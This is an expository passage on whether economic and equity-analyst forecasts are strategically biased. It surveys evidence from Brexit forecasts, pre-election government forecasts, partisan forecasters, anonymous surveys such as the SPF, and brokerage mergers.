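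A walk-down in earnings forecasts is therefore weak evidence of strategic bias on its own. Recessions hurt company earnings, more in some industries than in others, so forecasts would probably drift down somewhat even if analysts gained nothing from it. In the 2023 version, Patatoukas and colleagues do not reject the idea that managers and analysts also jointly manage expectations. The difficulty of forecasting downturns can explain why forecasts start too high, but it gives no obvious reason for them to finish too low, or for analysts to put good news into price targets while holding down their earnings forecasts.

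Difficulty and incentives can also work together. According to *The Interactive Role of Difficulty and Incentives in Explaining the Annual Earnings Forecast Walkdown* (2016), harder-to-forecast earnings have a wider range of plausible outcomes, which makes it easier for analysts to justify an optimistic number.

### Whether banks win companies their analysts already like

The comparison between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts has a weakness, because banks and companies choose each other. Lin and McNichols quote an analyst who claimed to have turned down two deals for every one that the investment bank Salomon had done in the previous year. If a bank underwrites only companies its analysts already admire, their favorable views of its clients don't show that the business relationship biased them. Companies also have good reason to hire the bank that values them most highly.

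A company's choice of bank can produce a large gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts without any misreporting. Suppose six banks each estimate the value of a company's shares, which are worth $20, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $3. If the company hires the bank with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about $23.80, while the other five will average $19.24. The affiliated analyst will, on average, look over $4.50 too optimistic compared with her rivals, although all six reported what they believed. Economists call this effect the winner's curse.

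On Lin and McNichols's five-point scale, lead underwriters' analysts were 0.20 points more favourable than unaffiliated analysts about three years before a share sale, about 0.5 points more favourable in the year before it, and 0.21 points more favourable three years after. This timing fits analysts who were courting a client, but it also fits sincere analysts, if companies sold shares through whichever bank's analyst was unusually keen at the time and that enthusiasm later faded.

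Selection also affects which analysts publish forecasts for a company. Lin and McNichols cite McNichols and O'Brien's finding that analysts tend to cover companies they view favourably. Pessimists are then underrepresented, so the consensus is too high even if every analyst in it is honest.

Whether an analyst is strategic or sincerely too optimistic matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes little difference to an investor who follows the advice. A rule that stops bankers from influencing analysts' pay weakens the incentive to misreport, but companies can still choose underwriters whose analysts already think highly of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers have compared different outputs of the same analyst and studied regulations and broker mergers that changed analysts' incentives.

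## Forecasts issued to sway a decision: Brexit and election campaigns

A referendum gives forecasters an unusually clear reason to misreport. Voters choose once, on a known date, so a forecast that favours one side can influence the result only if it is published before then. Forecasters can also publish a separate forecast for each possible result, and only the forecast for the actual result can be checked. In *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow (2024) ask whether forecasters took advantage of these conditions before Britain voted on June 23, 2016 to leave the European Union.

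### The safer lie

In their model, a forecaster knows how the economy will perform under Leave and under Remain. Each option has a good and a bad possible outcome, equally likely beforehand. She publishes a forecast for each, and a voter who takes both at face value chooses Remain if

f(Remain) + σ ≥ f(Leave)

where σ is the voter's own leaning toward Remain, which the forecaster cannot see. A Remain victory is worth ρ to her. She also values her reputation, which is the probability the market gives to her being a forecaster who never lies. It falls to zero if the outcome contradicts her forecast, but the market only ever sees the outcome of the option that wins.

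In their numerical example, σ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and her reputation starts at 0.95. The good and bad outcomes are 0.1 apart for each option, and even the bad Remain outcome beats the good Leave outcome by 0.6. Suppose she learns that either option would turn out well. If she says so, Leave wins with probability 0.15. If she publishes the bad figure for Leave instead, that probability falls to 0.10. The lie is worth 0.05ρ to her and costs her reputation only if Leave wins anyway, so it pays when

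0.05ρ > 0.10 × 0.95

which means a ρ above 1.9. Now suppose that either option would turn out badly, and she publishes the good figure for Remain. This also cuts Leave's chance from 0.15 to 0.10, but Remain then wins nine times in ten and exposes her. The lie pays only if 0.05ρ exceeds 0.90 × 0.95, or ρ exceeds 17.1. In the full solution, she lies only about Leave when ρ is between 1.9 and 15.4. Above 15.4 she sometimes lies about both, because a forecaster who is already lying about Leave has less reputation left to lose.

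The more uncertain an option's outcome is, the bigger the lie voters will believe about it. If the bad Leave outcome were 0.2 below the good one, publishing it would cut Leave's chance by 10 points instead of 5. The first prediction is therefore that a forecaster who favours Remain will distort her forecast for Leave, the less likely and more uncertain option, at least as often as her forecast for Remain. In the earlier formula for a partisan incentive, where the forecaster adds b/2c, this amounts to a smaller c for the forecast that will probably never be tested.

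The second prediction is that forecasters with more influence over voters lie more. The third is that if Leave wins, a forecaster who published a gloomy figure repeats it at first, then moves toward her honest forecast over the following months, using new data as an excuse. If she dropped the figure the next morning, having learned nothing new about the economy, she would reveal that she never believed it. In a version of the example where voters know she may be lying, she still lies about Leave first.

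The model's single forecaster has far more influence than any one bank had in 2016. If her lie cut Leave's chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.15 to 0.149, ρ would have to exceed about 142 for her to prefer lying. Lying about Leave was also riskier than in the example, since forecasters gave Leave a 37 percent chance just before the vote. But real audiences cannot easily tell a lie from a bad forecast, so the penalty for lying is smaller than the model assumes.

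### Banks and other forecasters in July 2016

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, publishes a monthly collection of growth forecasts from named institutions. Bizzotto and colleagues used forecasts from 44 of these institutions, covering January 2012 to April 2018. They assumed that financial institutions had more to lose from Brexit than the consultancies, research institutes and trade associations in the survey, and compared how the two groups' forecasts for 2017 changed around the referendum. They repeated the comparison with three other measures of what a forecaster had at stake.

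| Forecasters with a stake | Remain forecasts, March–June 2016 | Leave forecasts, July 2016 | Leave forecasts, August–November 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | −0.06 | −0.73 | −0.36 |
| Based in the City of London | 0.02 | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Largest falls in share price after the vote | −0.05 | −0.47 | −0.36 |
| Largest share of British owners | −0.03 | −0.51 | −0.42 |

The figures are differences in forecast growth relative to other forecasters, in percentage points. All the July differences are statistically significant, but none in the Remain column is. The groups in the four rows overlap heavily, so their results are not independent evidence. By the end of 2016 the gap between financial institutions and other forecasters had almost disappeared.

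In July 2016, the average forecast for economic growth in 2017 was 0.48 percent. Actual growth was about 1.8 percent. Financial institutions had made half of the forecasts in earlier years. If they also made half of the July forecasts, they predicted growth of roughly 0.1 percent and the other forecasters predicted roughly 0.85 percent. On that assumption, even forecasters with little at stake were about a percentage point too low, and the financial institutions' extra pessimism explains only a little over a quarter of the average error.

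Bizzotto and colleagues measured each forecaster's influence by counting how often the British media had mentioned it in 2015, before the campaign. Among financial institutions, those with more mentions forecast 0.42 points less growth under Leave than those with fewer. When they gave more weight to mentions in newspapers popular with undecided voters, the difference was about 0.5 points.

There is less evidence that forecasts changed anyone's vote. On May 23 the Treasury announced that leaving the EU would reduce output by 3.6 to 6 percent within two years. Bizzotto and colleagues compared people whom the British Election Study happened to interview in the five days before the announcement with those it interviewed in the five days after. The later group were about 5 points more likely to say they understood the issues and about 4 points more likely to say they would vote. These answers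 show that people were paying attention, but not that they believed the forecast. Other campaign news from the same days could have had the same effect.

### Could the banks have believed it?

Banks probably do not have a general habit of overreacting to bad news or revising their forecasts faster than others do. Bizzotto and colleagues looked for a similar gap after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the French vote against the EU constitution in 2005 and the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, and found none. Financial institutions were also no less accurate than other forecasters between 1998 and 2015.

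Another possibility is that forecasters were giving newspapers the stories their readers wanted. If so, the gloomiest forecasts should have come from institutions that appeared often in papers with many Remain-supporting readers, such as *The Guardian*. Bizzotto and colleagues found no extra pessimism among these forecasters, but they did find it among those who appeared often in papers popular with Leave supporters or undecided voters. This pattern fits better with forecasters trying to persuade readers than with trying to please them. A wish for publicity alone also explains it poorly, because that should push forecasters to both sides of the consensus.

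The possibility that forecasters were sincerely pessimistic about Brexit in particular is harder to rule out. Banks that served European clients from London had good reason to expect trouble, and their economists may have assumed that the rest of the economy would suffer as their employers would. Such an economist would publish a normal forecast for Remain and a very low one for Leave, then raise the Leave forecast as better data arrived. Those forecasts would match the model's first and third predictions even though the economist never lied. Forecasts from earlier shocks cannot rule out this explanation, because those shocks did not threaten the banks in the same way.

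The components of the growth forecasts give this reading some support. In July, financial institutions forecast 2.3 points less investment growth than others and 1.1 points less export growth, but about half a point more growth in government consumption. A sincere pessimist would expect this pattern if the government spent more to soften a slump, though a forecaster could also make up such a detailed scenario. The two groups had also disagreed somewhat about Remain. Before the vote, financial institutions were already forecasting 0.7 points less import growth than others and 0.7 points less investment growth, though the difference in investment is less certain.

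The case for strategy therefore depends mostly on the finding about influence, because a sincere belief has no obvious connection with media coverage. Bizzotto and colleagues compared financial institutions only with one another and argue that these had the same stakes. But the most mentioned institutions are probably the largest, and may have had the most to lose in Britain. One of the counts includes every mention in Google News, whether or not the article concerned a forecast, so it partly measures size. The comparison is also small, because the survey data average about 22 forecasts a month, and only about 11 financial institutions are likely to have contributed in July 2016.

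### Forecasts made after the vote

The Treasury collected the individual Leave forecasts in this comparison between July 1 and July 13, after the referendum, so none of them could have influenced the vote. Its survey asks for the most likely outcome, which before June 23 meant growth under Remain. Bizzotto and colleagues therefore use the July figures as a stand-in for what each institution was saying about Leave just before the vote. They justify this with the model's third prediction, that a forecaster who has lied will not change her number immediately. Their tests of the first two predictions thus partly assume that the third is correct.

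They do offer outside evidence from Consensus Economics, a survey firm that asked forecasters in June, before the vote, what they expected under Leave, without attributing the answers. The average answer was the same as the average of the attributed forecasts in July. But matching averages do not show that the gap between banks and others existed before the vote. If both groups had forecast 0.5 percent in June, and the banks had then cut their figure to 0.1 while the others raised theirs to 0.9, the average would not have changed.

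Banks had reasons to become gloomier in the week after the vote. The share prices of the financial institutions in the sample fell by an average of 16 percent in two trading days, and the prime minister resigned. Banks also suffered after Lehman collapsed, but their forecasts did not diverge from everyone else's then.

Growth in 2017 is an imperfect test of the forecasts because it depended partly on policy. The Bank of England cut interest rates in August 2016, and the government did not begin the formal withdrawal until March 2017. An honest forecaster who had expected no rate cut or a faster exit would have been too pessimistic. This could explain much of the error that all forecasters shared. It can also explain why the gap between banks and other forecasters closed from August, if the rate cut reassured banks more. It does not explain the gap in July unless the two groups already disagreed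 about what policymakers would do.

Leiser (2026), in *Brexit as a Forecasting Laboratory*, estimates that Brexit had reduced GDP by 6 to 8 percent by 2025, and concludes that mainstream economists were broadly right but underestimated the long-run loss. This finding makes it more plausible that the pessimists in 2016 were sincere, but a large loss over nine years does not justify a forecast of near-zero growth in 2017.

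The July gap looks real and specific to Brexit. Either deliberate pessimism or sincere pessimism that was strongest at the biggest banks would explain it. Individual banks' pre-referendum forecasts of what would follow a Leave vote would show whether the gap existed when it could still influence voters, but not what the banks believed.

### Government forecasts before elections

Governments have an interest in optimistic forecasts before an election, and because elections recur, researchers can study more than a single vote. Cipullo and Reslow (2021), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model a government whose competence affects growth. Voters treat a high growth forecast as a sign of competence, so the government inflates its forecast until the expected gain in votes no longer justifies the loss of accuracy. As with other partisan incentives, it does this even when voters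 expect it.

Cipullo and Reslow compared the errors in government forecasts with those of other forecasters, both during and outside campaigns. The table shows how much more optimistic government forecasts were during campaigns, in percentage points of growth.

| | Usual time of election | Forecast for the election year | Forecast for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1972–2018 | November | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.27 |
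| Sweden, 1994–2018 | September | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| United Kingdom, 1998–2010 | Spring | 0.16 | 0.02 (not significant) |

Cipullo and Reslow describe the effect as an overestimate of 10 to 13 percent of the growth rate, so a government that would otherwise forecast 2.5 percent growth forecasts about 2.8 percent. The published version, *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022), gives the range as 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

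The timing fits the model. By November, most of the year's data are in and would soon expose an inflated forecast for that year, so a government has more reason to inflate its forecast for the next year. In spring, the current year is still uncertain enough for a government to inflate its forecast. In the United States, the bias in next-year forecasts was about 0.43 points when the president could run again and close to zero when he could not, although the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level.

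The American evidence comes from respondents whom the Livingston survey classifies as "government". The survey is anonymous, so their forecasts could hardly win votes unless they were repeating figures that the administration had also published. The timing does not remove this weakness. The British estimate uses thousands of forecasts but covers only three general elections.

Sweden offers a better comparison because several public agencies there publish forecasts, as does the Ministry of Finance. Only the ministry's forecasts became more optimistic before elections. The agencies presumably had much the same information, but their heads were not running for office.

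Britain's experience is less favourable to the strategic explanation. In 2010 a new government moved official forecasting from the Treasury to the independent Office for Budget Responsibility to end political interference. Errors became smaller overall, but Cipullo and Reslow found that the pre-election optimism remained. They conclude that outsourcing does not necessarily remove the bias. Some of the earlier optimism may also never have been political, although by the end of their data the office had produced forecasts ahead of only two general elections.

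Official forecasts can be optimistic because of budget rules as well as elections. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Frankel and Schreger showing that European governments' forecasts were especially optimistic when their deficits were close to the EU limit of 3 percent of GDP. A higher growth forecast makes a budget appear to comply. The paper also cites a 2008 study by Dreher and colleagues, which found that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for a country became more optimistic as its elections approached.

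### Forecasters with a party

An economist may also want a party to win for personal reasons, whatever her employer's interests. In a later version of the same paper, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) linked forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations, using sources that included campaign donations, voter registration and employment history. In a 2023 presentation of the work, they reported matching 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans. Under Democratic presidents, both groups forecast annual growth of about 2.6 percent two quarters ahead. Under Republican presidents, Democrats forecast 2.7 percent and Republicans 3.1 percent. The difference persisted when the researchers left out any one presidency.

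Republican forecasters were also less accurate under Republican presidents, so their optimism did not reflect better information. Kay and colleagues still attribute the optimism to belief. Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, and Lakdawala said in Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025) that these forecasters "genuinely believe tax cuts boost growth more" than Democrats do.

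The absence of a gap under Democratic presidents supports this, because a Republican trying to help the party would have had as much reason to talk the economy down then. Republican and Democratic forecasters also did not differ significantly in their forecasts for inflation, unemployment and interest rates, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity. Sincere forecasters rely more on their prior beliefs about growth because it is harder to forecast, but that difficulty would also make a deliberate exaggeration hardest to detect.

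If Kay and colleagues are right, two groups of professionals who follow the same economy can sincerely differ by 0.4 points for decades. That is more than half the Brexit gap, so a difference of that kind between banks and other forecasters could arise without anyone lying.

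## Anonymous against attributed forecasts

Comparisons between groups of forecasters seldom rule out the possibility that their forecasts differ because they sincerely disagree. Removing the name from a forecast changes what the same forecaster can gain from it. If being named gives forecasters an incentive to misreport, their anonymous forecasts should be closer to what they believe. The direction in which these should differ from named forecasts depends on the incentive.

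| Incentive | Forecasts with names | Expected change without names |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Too close to the public view | Spread widens |
| Contest or publicity | Too far from the public view | Spread narrows |
| Partisan | Too high or too low on average | Lean may shrink or grow |

A forecaster can't win a prize or impress a client with an anonymous forecast, but she can still use it to move the published average. In the earlier formula she adds b/2c to her honest forecast, where c is how heavily she is penalized for inaccuracy. Anonymity lowers c because nobody can blame her for a miss, and if c halves while b stays the same, the distortion doubles. Anonymity may also lower b, her benefit from distorting the forecast, because one reply among 32 moves the average by only 1/32 of the distortion, and an unsigned reply can't persuade anyone through her reputation.

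Croushore (1993), then at the Philadelphia Fed, set out the case for anonymity in the SPF in *Introducing*. An economist whose name stays off her forecast can report what she believes about interest rates "even if it contradicts her firm's official position". She can also forecast something extreme, such as 5 percent growth in 1994, without feeling that she has to conform. But she gets no credit for a good forecast and no blame for a bad one, so some economists expect her to be less accurate. Croushore (2010), in *Philadelphia Fed Forecasting Surveys*, added that forecasters who want attention may try to stand out from other forecasters when their names are published.

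Anonymity removes accountability, which complicates any test based on accuracy. An economist may report exactly what she believes in an anonymous survey but spend less time on the forecast, so that her belief is less well informed. Her forecast would then be more honest but less accurate than one published under her name.

### Lamont's test on an anonymous panel

Lamont found that economists in the attributed *Business Week* survey grew bolder with experience. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* tested the same idea on the SPF and got the opposite result. Stark traced the conflict to a difference in the two surveys' methods and suggested that a more general theory of forecasting could explain both results. Croushore later drew the contrast that Lamont's forecasters were named, while Stark's were anonymous.

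Most attributed surveys have also failed to reproduce Lamont's result. Anonymity could explain why the pattern is missing from the SPF, but its absence there is weak evidence about how naming forecasters affects their predictions.

The SPF panel was also poorly suited to detecting Lamont's effect, most of which came from 11 economists who founded firms under their own names. Of the 36 participants in one SPF round that Croushore described in 1993, 13 came from Wall Street firms, 8 from banks, 7 from other private companies, 3 from university research centers and only 5 from consultancies. Even if all five consultants owned their firms, they would have had little influence on an average across the panel.

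Many of the forecasters were also new. Participation had fallen below 20 by 1988, and the Philadelphia Fed brought it back into the 30s by inviting new people when it took over the survey in 1990. Someone who joined then had at most seven years in the survey when Stark's paper appeared. At Lamont's rate of 0.22 percentage points a decade, that person would have moved only about 0.15 points further from the consensus. Longer records may combine two people under one code number, which would make a newcomer look like a veteran.

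### The same figures in two surveys

Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were even more spread out in the anonymous SPF than in *Business Week*. Anonymity should widen the spread if economists herd when their names are attached. But the researchers had also estimated that *Business Week* forecasters exaggerate, giving their private information about twice the honest weight. In their model the spread is proportional to that weight, so if the same people reported honestly, the standard deviation within a year would fall from an average of 0.84 points to about 0.4. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that the SPF may contain more exaggeration than the attributed survey, though they say the question needs more careful work.

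Carelessness could have the same effect, because an economist has more reason to check a forecast that will be printed beside her name. Gemmi and Valchev say the SPF is known for outliers, and they discard any forecast more than five interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the forecasts). A few such outliers can dominate a measure of spread. Suppose 35 economists submit forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and one more mistypes a figure and submits a forecast five points from their average. The standard deviation for all 36 is then 0.96 points.

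Another possibility is that forecasters give the SPF the same numbers they publish under their own names. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that economists often seem to send anonymous surveys the numbers they have already prepared for public release. Preparing a different number takes extra work that nobody rewards. Economists may also worry that the anonymous survey's editor, who knows who they are, would notice if the two numbers differed. Gemmi and Valchev present direct evidence that SPF respondents give the same forecasts to surveys that name them, and attribute this to convenience. They conclude that any strategic considerations in forecasters' public work carry over into their SPF answers.

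This reuse weakens a simple comparison between surveys. The economist in the earlier example honestly forecasts 2.60 but publishes 2.74 to improve her chances in an accuracy contest. If she also sends 2.74 to the SPF, a researcher who assumes that anonymous answers are honest will conclude that she does not misreport. If seven out of ten such economists do this and the other three give the SPF their honest forecasts, an exaggeration of 0.14 points shows up as an average difference of 0.04. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and any difference between the same people's named and anonymous forecasts probably understates how much being named changes what they publish.

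Matching figures are not evidence of distortion either, because an economist who believes 2.60 and reports it everywhere will also give both surveys the same number. To test whether the shared number is biased, Gemmi and Valchev instead look at how forecasters respond to different kinds of news.

Marinovic and colleagues propose pooling everyone who appears in both surveys to test whether forecasters are honest in one and strategic in the other. This would remove differences between the two panels, which remain when only the spreads are compared. But it would test both assumptions together, so a null result could mean that forecasters are honest in both surveys or strategic in both.

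### Who can still work out the name

The Philadelphia Fed now discloses more about SPF participants than it once did. Croushore wrote in 1993 that the bank did not release any participants' names, but it now publishes a list of contributors. The Fed says each contributor also has the same code number for every variable.

An outsider could identify some SPF contributors who reuse their public figures. Suppose a bank is on the list of contributors, and its published forecasts for growth, inflation and unemployment all match the figures under one SPF code. A reader could then reasonably attach the bank's name to that code and to its earlier forecasts. An economist who gives the SPF different numbers from those they publish would be much harder to identify. Anonymity therefore gives the most protection to forecasters who use it to depart from their public forecasts, but they may not risk doing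 so if they don't know how well it protects them.

Participation is voluntary, so an anonymous panel's forecasts also depend on who chooses to answer. In *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, Clements (2021) studied the SPF from 1991 to 2014, when an average of 39.3 people responded to each survey. About 1.4 joined and 1.4 left each quarter, so roughly one in seven left in a year. People who were about to leave made less accurate forecasts of GDP growth than those who stayed.

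Researchers know little about why forecasters leave anonymous surveys. Clements notes that poor forecasters may be driven out despite their anonymity if they publish essentially the same forecasts under their own names. In that case the incentives of the attributed surveys would determine who is in the anonymous one. The decision to leave could also cause the poor forecasts, since someone who plans to stop may put in less effort. Marinovic and colleagues add that anonymous surveys typically keep panelists whose long-term accuracy is satisfactory, so even there forecasters have a reason to maintain a good record.

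People who stay on a panel can still skip a round. Clements cites work by López-Pérez suggesting that fewer forecasters answer the European Central Bank's survey when uncertainty is high, perhaps because a forecast then takes more effort. If the least certain economists are the ones who don't reply, the published answers will overstate agreement and confidence just when readers most want to know how far opinions differ. Promising anonymity would not bring those economists back if they are deterred by the effort.

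### Forecasts that only colleagues can attribute

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, shows why it matters who can see a forecaster's name. Its members submit economic forecasts, and the public learns only years later who submitted which. David Romer published a data set of these individual forecasts in 2010, and several studies, including *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members* (2013), have examined members' forecasts for signs of strategy.

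Rülke and Tillmann, in *Do FOMC Members Herd?* (2011), found no herding in members' forecasts of growth and unemployment. Members' inflation forecasts were scattered away from the consensus, especially those of members without a vote at the time. In a companion study, Tillmann found that non-voters who favored higher interest rates tended to forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who favored lower rates tended to forecast less. Members without a vote can still influence the decision through argument, including through their inflation forecasts.

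Sincere belief could explain part of this pattern, because anyone who expects high inflation has a good reason to want higher rates. It is less clear why the connection should be stronger for members without a vote. Most regional bank presidents vote only in some years, so differences in character between voters and non-voters are a less likely explanation than they would be between two professions.

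Committee members gain little publicity from a forecast that the public cannot attribute for years, but they still want to persuade the colleagues in the room. Gemmi and Valchev use the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which stay confidential for five years, as an example of forecasts without strategic incentives. The delay removes competition for clients and press coverage, but it would not stop a forecaster from trying to influence the policymakers who read the figures at once.

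### When Thomson Reuters withheld analysts' names

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from equity research. Thomson Reuters, which distributes analysts' reports and forecasts to investors, began publishing some of this research anonymously. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* compares the earnings forecasts of analysts who became anonymous with those of analysts who remained named. After the switch, the anonymous analysts' forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate relative to those of the named analysts.

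Using named analysts as a comparison group separates the effect of anonymity from changes that affected everybody. Suppose that both groups' forecasts are 10 cents per share too high before one group switches to anonymity, and that afterwards the anonymous group's are 5 cents too high and the named group's 8. Market conditions may have lowered everyone's forecasts by 2 cents, and the other 3 cents of the anonymous group's fall are the estimated effect of anonymity. A comparison using the SPF has no period before the switch, because SPF forecasters have been anonymous to readers from the start.

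The gain in accuracy is informative because anonymity could have made analysts lazy. Suppose an analyst's forecast typically misses by 20 cents for reasons unrelated to incentives, and she adds 10 cents to please somebody. Her expected squared error is 20² + 10², or 500. If anonymity halves what she adds but she also works less, so that her typical miss rises to 21 cents, her expected squared error falls to 21² + 5², or 466. The anonymous analysts in Lin's study may likewise have worked less than before, but any accuracy they lost through lower effort was smaller than what they gained elsewhere.

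Lin found that anonymity had larger effects on analysts whose brokerages had no existing investment-banking relationship with the company. This seems surprising, since banking business is the best-known reason for optimism, and Lin concludes that anonymity relieves analysts of pressure from their brokerages to curry favor with clients. The likely explanation is that the brokerage always knows who wrote the forecast. If the company is already a client, the brokerage's managers can press the analyst directly, so withholding her name from investors changes little. Without such a relationship, an optimistic analyst may be hoping that the company's managers will notice her, grant her access and perhaps give her employer business later, but they can't reward her if they don't know who wrote the forecast.

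The effects were also larger for analysts who were hard to identify through other sources, which is good evidence that anonymity itself caused them. If the anonymous group had become more cautious for some unrelated reason, such as a change in the companies it covered, the effects should have been about the same whether or not an outsider could find out an analyst's name.

Selection remains a concern because brokerages have some choice over which of their research goes to which data service. If those that accepted anonymity were also trying to improve their research, their forecasts would have become more accurate even with names attached. If a brokerage wanted to protect its analysts from angry managers, it would have selected analysts who were already under pressure, and the effect on them would overstate anonymity's effect on analysts in general.

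### Names removed after publication

Analysts' names have also disappeared from databases long after publication, which can mislead researchers but is not evidence about the analysts' incentives. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2008), in *Rewriting History*, compared seven downloads of the I/B/E/S recommendations database made between 2000 and 2007. The historical records should have matched, but 5,003 recommendations lost their analysts' names between the 2002 and 2003 downloads, and another 18,064 did between 2003 and 2004. The owner, Thomson Financial, attributed the problems to data-handling errors and had restored these names by the 2007 download.

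Bold recommendations were overrepresented among the changed records in every earlier download, which shows that the changes were not random. It doesn't show that bold analysts were especially likely to lose their names, or that someone was shielding them, because the changed records also include recommendations that had been altered, added or deleted. Missing names made up only about a tenth of all the changes between downloads.

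All those analysts knew their names would appear, so removing the names later could not have affected their recommendations. The named and anonymous recommendations in the 2004 download had therefore largely been published under the same conditions. If the anonymous ones happened to be bolder, a researcher comparing the two groups would have seen what seemed to be an effect of anonymity.

Missing names also matter for research that follows analysts' careers over time. Ljungqvist and colleagues warn that restoring the names may affect whether others can replicate such work. The removals do not directly threaten Hong and Kubik's findings on optimism and promotion, because those rest on earnings forecasts, not recommendations.

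Earnings forecasts have had a similar problem more recently. *good bye ibes*, an online summary of a 2023 paper by Law, reports that by August 2021 about 21 percent of annual earnings forecasts for companies outside the United States had anonymized analyst codes, up from roughly 3 percent. The share for American companies was below 0.2 percent. Cross-referencing another file from the same provider recovered 55.7 percent of the lost identities, so many of these analysts were not anonymous to anyone with access to both files.

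### Asking the same person twice

A cleaner test would be to ask the same economists for the same quantity on the same day, and randomly choose whose answers to print with a name. Random assignment would address differences between panels, and collecting the answers before the economists had prepared a public forecast would make them less likely to reuse it. They would also have to believe that neither their employers nor the organizers could trace an unsigned answer. Otherwise, an economist whose firm has an official position would have strong reason to repeat it.

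If the unsigned answers were less spread out than the signed ones, publicity or a contest would probably explain the difference. If they were more spread out, that would suggest that forecasters herd when they are named, provided that the organizers had checked for typing errors and guesses. A difference in the averages would suggest that names encourage a lean in one direction, but equal averages could hide a partisan lean in both sets.

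Even this test would miss some errors. An economist who sincerely overrates her own information gives the same bold forecast whether or not anyone knows it is hers, and so does one who has repeated a strategic forecast for so long that she believes it. The test can reveal distortion that depends on forecasters being recognized, but it can't show that their anonymous forecasts are well founded.

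## Natural and field experiments that changed forecasters' incentives

Researchers can seldom randomly assign conflicts of interest to forecasters, but sometimes a merger, a new competitor or a regulator changes the incentives of some forecasters and not others. If the cause is unrelated to what the forecasters believe, a change in their forecasts is better evidence of strategy than a difference between the forecasts of banks and consultancies. For example, a merger between two brokerages gives an analyst no reason to sincerely think better of a company.

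To estimate the effect, researchers usually compare two changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here T is the average for the group whose incentives changed, C is the average for a comparison group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. In the earlier example, optimism fell by 5 cents among the analysts who became anonymous and by 2 cents among the named analysts, so the estimated effect was a fall of 3 cents. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the groups and anything that moves both equally, such as a stock-market boom. The estimate is wrong if the two averages would have changed by different amounts anyway. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the event, so they check whether the two groups moved together before it.

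In the earlier b/2c formula, an outside event can reduce an analyst's bias by lowering b, her reward for pleasing a company, or raising c, her penalty for inaccuracy.

### Brokerage mergers that removed a rival

When two brokerages merge and each has an analyst covering the same company, the new firm usually keeps only one of them. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, studied 15 such mergers between 1984 and 2005, which affected 948 US companies. When Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody in 1994, for example, both covered 234 of the same companies. Of Kidder's 51 analysts, 9 stayed, 28 moved to other brokerages and 14 disappeared from the data.

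The affected companies lost about one analyst each relative to similar companies, and the average forecast of their annual earnings became more optimistic by 0.13 percent of the share price. For a $50 share, that added 6.5 cents to a forecast that typically already exceeded actual earnings by about $1.35. The effect depended heavily on how many analysts had followed the company before the merger.

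| Analysts before the merger | Increase in optimism (percent of share price) | For a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78 | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17 | 8.5 cents |
| More than 20 | 0.03 (not significant) | 1.5 cents |

The overall increase is significant only at the 10 percent level, but several checks support it. Average optimism rose after 12 of the 15 mergers. It did not change for companies that only one of the merging brokerages had followed. Forecasts from analysts at other brokerages rose by 0.11 percent of the share price, which cannot be explained by the merged firms keeping their more optimistic analysts.

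Hong and Kacperczyk offer two reasons why rivals restrain bias. The first is that with more analysts, one is more likely to be independent enough to publish bad news, which the others can then hardly ignore. In their example, more than twenty analysts followed Citibank, but the warning in October 2007 that it might go bankrupt came from Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at a lower-tier brokerage. The second reason is that a company has to spend more to keep many analysts friendly than to keep a few.

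In the study's ordinary comparison across companies, having one fewer analyst was associated with at most 0.02 percentage points more optimism, and in some versions with none. This comparison is misleading because analysts prefer to follow companies they like, so widely followed companies attract more optimistic analysts, which hides much of the effect of competition.

A possible innocent explanation is that the remaining analysts lost information, since they can no longer read their former rival's reports. *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?* proposes that analysts with fewer rivals may also do less research, or feel less pressure to herd. Less research would normally make errors larger in both directions. It would produce sincere optimism only if analysts relied more on what the company's managers told them.

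Measuring optimism against reported earnings also carries a risk, because companies have some control over what they report. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) used 27 brokerage mergers to show that when a change of analysts shifts the consensus forecast, the company's reported earnings shift by about the same amount, through accounting adjustments. If a forecast rises by 10 cents and the company then reports 10 cents more in earnings, the measured bias stays the same. Hong and Kacperczyk found no change in the affected companies' earnings, so such adjustments probably did little to distort their estimate.

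### A crowd of outside forecasters

Analysts also gained rivals after 2011, when a former hedge fund analyst founded Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast company earnings. Its contributors include professional investors, amateurs and students, most of whom have no need to please a company's managers. Almost all of their forecasts are for the current quarter, for which analysts tend to publish low numbers that companies can beat.

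*Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?* (Jame, Markov and Wolfe, 2017) compared companies that Estimize contributors started to cover in 2012 with similar companies that still had no Estimize coverage in 2015. Analysts' short-term pessimism about the newly covered companies fell by 63 percent between 2009–2011 and 2013–2015, while it barely changed for the others. The difference between the two groups' changes was about 35 percent of a standard deviation across companies. Jame and colleagues estimated that losing one analyst in the merger study had an effect of about 5 percent of a standard deviation, though that study measured a different bias.

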